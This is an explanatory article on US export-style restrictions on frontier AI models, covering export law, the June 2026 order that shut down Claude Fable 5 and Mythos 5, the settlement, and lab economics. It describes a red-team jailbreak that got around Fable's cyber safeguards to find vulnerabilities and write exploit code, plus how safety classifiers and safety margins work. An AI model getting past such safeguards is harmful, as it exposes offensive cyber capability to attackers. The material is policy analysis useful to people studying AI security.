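# Export-style restrictions on frontier AI models in a global market

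## What does it mean to restrict the export of an AI model?

An export-style restriction on an AI model limits who may hold or use the model according to their country, nationality or organisation. Governments can impose such restrictions by law, and AI companies can impose them on their customers. The models in dispute are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell in much of the world.

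Until recently, US export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) described this as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

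The order intensified a debate about security and money. Some argue that frontier labs have to sell almost everywhere to pay for training and data centres, so a rule that shuts them out of much of the market cannot last. Others argue that some capabilities should go only to approved customers, and that the labs can afford this. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing exactly what the rule restricts, because "the model" can mean several things.

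### Weights, access and outputs

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things an export restriction could control: the model's weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any use of the running model.

A model's weights are the file of learned numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the maker's help or knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls, gave the fullest official account of why this matters in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS explained that a model's architecture is often public or open to reverse engineering, whereas producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Once the weights exist, any ordinary computer can store and copy them. Someone who holds them can also more easily remove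 the safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. So a control on weights governs where copies of the file may be stored and how well their holders guard them. It also has to succeed every time, since nobody can recall a leaked file. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights once and keeps the model's full abilities permanently.

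Customers of a closed model such as Claude have hosted access. They type into an app, or their software sends a request through a programming interface (an API), and the answer comes back while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can withdraw access at any moment, so it can correct a mistaken approval. The hard part is identifying users. A provider that must exclude certain people has to establish who is behind each account, and the account holder may not be the user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that businesses build models into internal tools and autonomous agents. A foreign contractor can then reach a restricted model through a system that forwards requests automatically, which gives the business that owns the system its own compliance problem.

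Restrictions can also cover particular outputs, such as working attack code or troubleshooting advice for someone making a chemical weapon, without limiting who can use the model. The provider enforces these restrictions with safeguards that apply to citizens and foreigners alike. The safeguards fail when users find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or staging a request so that the model answers anyway.

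Output filters offer protection only while the provider keeps the weights to itself. The more someone trusts those filters, the less it matters to them who has an account, so much of the argument about access is about how well the filters work.

### The list, the licence and the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes US export controls on commercial goods and technology, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out the detailed rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code. Advanced AI chips, for example, come under code 3A090. The item's code, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it determine whether the exporter needs a licence, meaning government permission for that transaction.

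Officials review applications under a stated policy, which can matter more than the licence requirement. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban, while a "presumption of approval" is mostly paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the policy without changing the list of controlled items. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, moved certain semiconductors from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Licence exceptions also let defined classes of transaction go ahead without an application.

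An export does not have to cross a border. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, the code has legally been exported to India. The rule does not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. It matters a great deal to AI labs because they employ many researchers from abroad.

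BIS can impose a licence requirement faster than it can make a public rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the "is informed" letter, in which BIS notifies one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually about specific buyers and often as a first step towards a public rule. The June 2026 order also took this form, but it covered every foreign national. Secrecy is useful when officials fear that publicity would tip off a buyer or advertise a vulnerability, but it also prevents other companies from reading the standard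 and working out whether their own products meet it.

### The rule that put weights on the list

The United States has put model weights on its control list once, in January 2025, when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also created a list code, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed a threshold that companies could check, so it chose to control models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Training compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, but developers set a compute budget before training begins, so they know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS said it did not set the threshold lower because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered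 similar models, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

For models above the threshold, exporting the weights anywhere required a licence, with a presumption of denial for most destinations. Eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, got a presumption of approval, and companies headquartered there could use a licence exception if they met security conditions. The rule also covered some models trained abroad, because their developers had used chips made with American technology.

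What the rule left out is at least as interesting:

- It exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS knew of none above 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks.
- It exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one. Nobody would bother to steal a file when a better one was free. The floor would therefore have risen with every strong open release.
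- It did not apply the deemed-export rule to staff of companies based in the United States or the eighteen partners, so a lab's foreign researchers could have gone on working with the weights.
- It placed no new restrictions on use through apps and APIs. BIS presented this as a merit, because foreigners could go on using even the most advanced models while the weights stayed put.

That last choice reflected BIS's view in early 2025 that hosted access was the safe way to share a dangerous model. But in the order of June 2026, its parent department treated hosted access as the danger, because officials believed that a jailbreak had unlocked abilities that Anthropic's safeguards were supposed to block.

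The control on model weights was never tried in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed code 4E091 from the regulations only in November 2026, and until then companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied. The removal left the list with no entry written for model weights.

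### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Emailing a file of model weights to another country fits the ordinary idea of an export, but typing a question into a chatbot fits it much less well. For years, BIS's advice on similar services suggested that this kind of use was not an export.

In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking how its rules applied to companies that rent out computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover this service, since the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. Providers therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality. The exception was for providers who knew that their service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This exception covers some of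 the gravest misuse of AI and applies even if nothing has been exported, but only when the provider knows about the misuse. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, a second opinion in January 2011 built on the first and addressed deemed exports.

The closest precedent for AI models is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers abroad who used software on an American server without downloading it. BIS concluded that this was not an export of software, because the user sends data in and gets processed data back, much as a chatbot user does. But the same sentence of the opinion adds that "there may be export of technology in this context". The EAR treats software and technology as separate categories, and technology means, roughly, the information necessary to develop, produce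 or use a controlled item.

There are two main ways to argue that hosted access to a model is an export after all.

One argument is that giving users access to a model releases the model itself. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the general case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That may be right about the law's purpose, but its text still requires a release, and a user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The most likely reply is that users can distill the model, which means training another model on its answers to copy some of its abilities. If users can extract the model by asking enough questions, then perhaps answering those questions releases it.

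Harvard Law Review finds it a considerable stretch to treat access to a model as an export. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. The comparison between object code and model access is weaker if distillation is cheap and routine, and Anthropic has complained that labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. Still, the object-code exclusion is the closest analogy in the regulations, and it supports the view that access is not an export.

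The other argument concerns the model's answers. If a model tells a user abroad how to build something on the control list, that answer could itself be controlled technology, and the provider has clearly released it. This argument seems more promising and fits the 2014 reservation, but it justifies blocking only certain answers. To justify blocking all questions from all foreigners, officials would have to show that the provider's filters cannot stop the dangerous answers, which Rozenshtein observes is a question of fact. Answers that nobody has requested yet are also only "potential" technology.

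Commerce has written as though the matter were settled. It partly eased the June order two weeks later by lifting the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a set of named organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. That wording shows how the department interprets its powers but doesn't establish that it has them.

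The government could also use sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, so this approach would also be legally uncertain.

Congress has started to settle the question. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures also pass laws to remove doubts. The gap was still open on 26 June, when two congressmen introduced a separate Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported their complaint that Chinese firms could rent the chips they were not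 allowed to buy. Their bill would only let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes a loophole in American rules, which stopped the physical sale of advanced chips to China but let a Chinese company use the same chips over the internet from a data centre in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule to bring remote use into line with the controls on shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November.

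The rule requires a licence to export or transfer chips, anywhere in the world, when the seller knows that they will go into a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not declare remote use to be an export. "Large" means more than 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. A chip at the main threshold for code 3A090 scores 4,800, so the limit equals 2,500 such chips, or fewer faster ones. Morrison Foerster explain that the requirement also applies when an operator that already has the chips later changes their use. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

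The rule's stated purpose, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. So the rule restricts the means of making a model. It does not create a licence requirement for someone in Shanghai, or a Chinese citizen in Boston, to query a finished one. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The legal question for hosted models has changed little since June.

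### What the restrictions are for

Officials and their supporters give three main reasons for restricting frontier models, and each has something to it.

The most familiar motive for restricting exports is to keep a capability from rival states. BIS has argued since 2022 that certain foreign militaries and intelligence services would use advanced AI for planning, autonomous weapons, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. On this view, even a temporary lead is worth protecting. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, infers that the Diffusion Rule also aimed to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative.

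A different aim is to prevent misuse. The fear is that a model lowers the skill needed to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to run a serious cyberattack, so that small groups can do what once took a state. Nationality is a poor guide to this danger. US rules based on nationality will block many harmless users, such as a Canadian hospital's security team, but won't stop an American extortion gang. They may still help if the most capable attackers are mostly abroad.

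The third reason is to gain time. The Bureau of Industry and Security hoped that a staged release would let people understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread around the world. Similarly, if a model is good at finding software flaws, giving it to the people who maintain important software some months before everyone else lets them repair the flaws first. This is the least demanding of the three aims, since it can be met even if the capability eventually spreads.

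BIS also said that restrictions deprive foreign hospitals, schools and businesses of something valuable and lose American companies customers. The 2018 Act treats technological leadership as a security interest in its own right, so damage to the industry also harms security under the Act.

### Four tests

Whether a restriction "works" depends on four things, and people who disagree about it often have different ones in mind.

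An export restriction has to keep the capability from its target. The number of accounts a company closes doesn't show whether it has done so, since a rule can shut out millions of harmless users and still miss the one military laboratory it was meant for. A rule that many users evade may also still deny a rival the steady, large-scale use that would matter most.

A restriction also has to be practical to administer. This is a serious obstacle for rules based on customers' nationality, because BIS told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not need to ask about it. A company that never collected this information cannot apply such a rule overnight. Restricting by organisation or server location is easier, but the rule may not match the danger.

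A restriction must still let the lab cover its costs. Training a model costs the same however many customers it has, so each excluded buyer leaves the others to cover more of that cost. A wider ban blocks more of the people it is aimed at, but it also costs the lab more revenue. If the lab loses enough to fall behind, a company outside the government's reach will eventually have the best model.

Finally, a restriction works only if substitutes don't soon become available. BIS accepted this in 2025 when it exempted every closed model weaker than the best open one. How long the restriction must hold depends on its aim. If a comparable model becomes freely available after eight months, that delay is long enough to give defenders six months to repair their software, but not to deny the capability to a rival state.

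## What happened when the United States restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected users, arguing that it was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

The announcement unsettled a White House that had promised to leave AI companies alone. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change of approach. On 21 May President Trump abruptly declined to sign an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review new models. CIO Dive reports that technology executives and some of his advisers thought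 90 days was too long. The order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

That order, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a review process. They had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company could share such a model with the government for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

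None of this was in place when Anthropic released its next models a week later. Yet officials had told the company that the release would be the order's first test case, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange, stopped it from answering requests that looked like harmful cyber tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

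It is unclear how far the government had agreed to Fable's release. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody objected.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, an Anthropic partner and major investor, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's cyber safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

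Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday pressing Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

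The letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. This included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department threatened criminal charges if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest, it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

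Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If that is accurate, the department intended the shutdown. It used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the models from everyone, probably because export law let it act within hours.

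### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's side in a post on X that weekend, which Fortune (2026) reported. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. He said the administration then issued the control reluctantly. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had destroyed trust. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

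Anthropic's side denied that it had refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagreed about whether officials could reach Amodei. The government said he was at a wellness retreat, while the company's source denied there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

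In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before they sent the letter, and Anthropic left it running because it thought the finding was minor. The accounts differ on whether officials also asked for a repair and gave engineers enough information to make one. Most of the testimony comes from unnamed people with a stake in the answer, so outsiders can't settle the question. But the eventual repair took more than two weeks, so Anthropic could not have finished one that Friday afternoon and could only have offered a pause.

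Some observers suspected a different motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he could not tell whether the June order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes.

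### How serious was the bypass?

Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave Fable's users the full cyber abilities of Mythos, but Anthropic said that it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

Most of the public evidence favours Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Other cybersecurity experts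 wrote in an open letter that rival models could do the same things. The government says it also ran tests, but it has not published results that would allow a comparison.

Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and, beyond those, a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it could come from an attacker or a defender. A minor jailbreak gets a user into the safety margin or a little further, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor.

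An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none passed the bar set by Mythos. On that view, it matters little that a weaker model can do the same task, because it has no more dangerous capabilities for a bypass to expose. Fable did have such capabilities behind its filter, and someone had just got past part of that filter. Anthropic's tests show that this bypass gave attackers very little, but the next one could give them more, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

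Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The official's threshold of Mythos-level capability would avoid that only until several labs had models as capable as Mythos.

Lutnick's letter also warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. This reason had little to do with Amazon's report. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might copy the model by distillation. According to Axios, Anthropic was already keeping its best models from foreign adversaries. The order therefore mainly added restrictions on allies, foreigners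 living in the United States and, in practice, Americans.

Anthropic also objected to the process. It said the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". In a letter dated 18 June and published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress told Lutnick that he appeared to be making a significant new use of export control powers. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review preceded the order and that the law did not require one.

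Anthropic also had critics outside government. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that the company had promoted its product as a munition until officials believed it.

### From a ban to a list

One department had imposed the controls in a day at the president's direction, but removing them required many agencies to agree. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and Tom Brown, a co-founder, went through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office took part in the technical talks. According to a US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic arrived hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its changes inadequate and sent it back to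 do more.

The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained fully restricted.

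Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government was relying on knowing the customers. Commerce could name every organisation that would use Mythos 5 and drop any of them later, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public and depended on its filter. Nationality also no longer mattered within approved organisations, so a French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, even though a French bank could not.

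Four days later Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not return to everyone who had been using it, because Anthropic was still asking the government to allow access for more domestic partners and for Glasswing's foreign partners, who remained without the model even after the licence requirement ended.

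### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

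The 99% rate covers one known technique and doesn't measure how Fable will handle techniques that nobody has tried yet. CAISI's testing of the old and new safeguards is more relevant evidence for that. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, which had prompted the order, and that is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bypass had opened everything.

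The repair made Fable worse for some legitimate users. According to Anthropic, many had complained even before the shutdown that the safeguards were too broad. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no rate in its announcement. When the classifier wrongly flags a request, the user gets the weaker model, whether they are in the United States or abroad. This hurts Anthropic commercially, but in a very different way from losing all its customers abroad.

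Anthropic also made promises to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the fixes.
- It will set aside staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research and government testing.

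It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, given what the other models could do. Such a scale might have prevented the restrictions if both sides had accepted it beforehand.

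None of these terms concerns nationality or distillation. If the aim was to keep a capability from China's military, the announced settlement did nothing toward that beyond what Anthropic was already doing. The terms are much better suited to preventing misuse.

### OpenAI's turn

On the day Commerce approved the list for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of trusted partners. The government had asked for the limited release, and OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later, on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

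OpenAI acted on a request, so it faced no licence requirement or threat of prosecution over GPT-5.6. It also had no published standard to meet. Axios reports that OpenAI had no access to Anthropic's discussions with the White House and spent its days in its own technical talks. The company said reviews like this were not sustainable.

The GPT-5.6 preview weakens the theory that the June order was only meant to punish Anthropic, since OpenAI, a rival on better terms with the administration, got similar treatment. It doesn't rule the theory out, because OpenAI was politely asked to launch in phases, while Anthropic got an order that led to a shutdown, though OpenAI had the advantage of going after Anthropic. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House, and called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

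### The review regime since August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August, and the White House kept it secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Forlini (2026) reported that officials went over it with invited companies on 4 August and that only participating companies would learn the details.

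People briefed at those meetings described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and their access is logged in detail. Officials from several agencies share the work, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time for changes.

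The framework excludes open models, as the Diffusion Rule did, and explicitly says it places no restrictions on them after release. This exclusion will be harder to defend once an open model matches Mythos, because that model would not have to go through the review.

The delay could also be longer than the 30 days. Under the executive order, that period runs only until the company gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does.

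The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only, and that the June export controls were a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create mandatory licensing. The controls contradict the spirit of that promise but not its terms, which cover only what that section of the order authorises. The order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Commerce relied on the export control statute. A company that declines the review breaks no rule, but the think tank is right that the threat of a letter like the one of 12 June makes it hard to refuse.

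The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer stays out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Both criticisms can be true, because the labs with the most to lose from a letter will probably cooperate, while a developer that the government cannot reach or does not notice does not have to.

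The framework's secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. In September a coalition of groups from left and right called for the text to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for a global market, because a review that ends in worldwide release only delays foreign sales, while one that ends in release to a list of American partners is in effect an export restriction.

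### What can 18 days show?

The case is good evidence about how practical different restrictions are to administer. The nationality rule, imposed without warning, became a shutdown for everyone, while a list of named organisations was workable within two weeks. The comparison is flawed because Lutnick apparently wanted the shutdown and nobody seriously tried to apply the nationality rule. With several months' notice, Anthropic might have managed something narrower than a full shutdown.

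The case also showed how much of officials' time one model can take. Axios quotes a source who was surprised at how many agencies the government pulled in for a single technical issue. Officials could do that for Anthropic in June, but OpenAI was already waiting. A lasting regime would have to handle every major release from every leading lab, with rules that companies could read before they finished a model. The August framework may be an attempt at this, but outsiders cannot check because it is secret.

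The case offers little evidence on whether the order protected anyone. Turning a model off keeps it from foreign militaries but also from defenders, and Axios reported that the loss of Mythos 5 set back allies' cyber defences. Judging whether the benefit outweighed the harm would require evidence that an attacker had been using Fable for something that other models could not do. The government has not published any.

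We can learn even less from the episode about economic effects. Fable had been on sale for less than four days, so there was no normal level of sales to measure a loss against. The shutdown also cut off American customers, so it isn't evidence of what happens to a lab that loses only its foreign markets. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, and the company was telling them that it would restore access as soon as possible, so most had little reason to switch to another provider. A permanent ban would give them more reason to switch.

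The costs at the centre of the debate also build up over years. A lab plans training runs and signs contracts for computing power based on the revenue it expects over that time, and an interruption of less than three weeks barely tests those plans. Anthropic's survival in June is therefore poor evidence that a frontier lab can afford to lose its foreign customers. The government's quick retreat also does not show that economic pressure forced it to lift the controls, since officials gave a technical reason and a filter had been repaired.

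## Why does a frontier lab need so many customers?

A frontier lab spends billions of dollars on a model before anyone buys it, and it needs enough customers to earn that money back. This is the main argument for selling almost everywhere, and outsiders can now check it against one company's accounts. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

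### The break-even condition

Training a model is a fixed cost, which means that it does not depend on how much the lab sells. Call it F. Answering customers' requests costs something each time, mostly for chips and electricity, so that cost grows with use. The contribution margin, m, is the share of each dollar of revenue that remains after paying it. If a model earns R dollars over its commercial life, the lab has m × R dollars to put towards training, and it breaks even only if

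m × R ≥ F, which is the same as R ≥ F ÷ m.

A model that costs $10 billion to train and has a 60% margin, for example, needs about $16.7 billion in sales ($10 billion ÷ 0.6) to break even. A lab that expected $20 billion in sales could lose a sixth of them and still recover the training cost, while a lab that expected $17 billion could lose only about 2%. Whether a lab needs the whole world as its market therefore depends on how far its expected sales exceed the break-even point, not only on the size of its training bill.

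A model also earns top prices only until a better one overtakes it. If its lead lasts T years, the lab needs revenue at an annual rate of F ÷ (m × T). The model in the example has to earn $16.7 billion a year with a twelve-month lead, but about $33.3 billion a year with a six-month lead, because it must earn the same total in half the time.

The 60% margin is a guess, and estimates for Anthropic vary widely. Before the company published its accounts, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) put its gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. That is about 15% of revenue, which would leave a margin of 85%. The two figures probably count different things as the cost of serving. For a training cost of $10 billion, the choice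 makes a large difference:

| Contribution margin | Total revenue needed | Annual rate needed with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | $22.7 billion | $45.5 billion |
| 60% | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 85% | $11.8 billion | $23.5 billion |

The formula makes the lab's position look somewhat worse than it is, because a model can keep earning money at lower prices after a better one comes out, and some of the work that went into it carries over to the lab's next model.

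### How long does a model lead?

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. This is partly because Anthropic often replaces its own models and keeps the customers who switch to the new ones. Revenue was also growing so fast that most of it was bound to be recent. The figure is therefore weaker evidence that models have a six-month commercial life than it first appears, but it does suggest that if a lab stopped releasing competitive models, its revenue would suffer within months.

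Some direct evidence shows pressure on prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the company has so far gained much more revenue from extra use than it has lost from cheaper tokens (the units of text by which labs charge).

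A short lead makes delays expensive too. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, a tenth of a six-month lead. If a lab with such a lead waited 30 days for a government review while its rivals kept working, it would have about five months left to sell in, and it would have to earn about $40 billion a year from the model in the example instead of $33.3 billion. If every lab had to wait the same 30 days, none would fall behind the others, though all might lose ground to developers outside the government's reach.

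### What does training cost?

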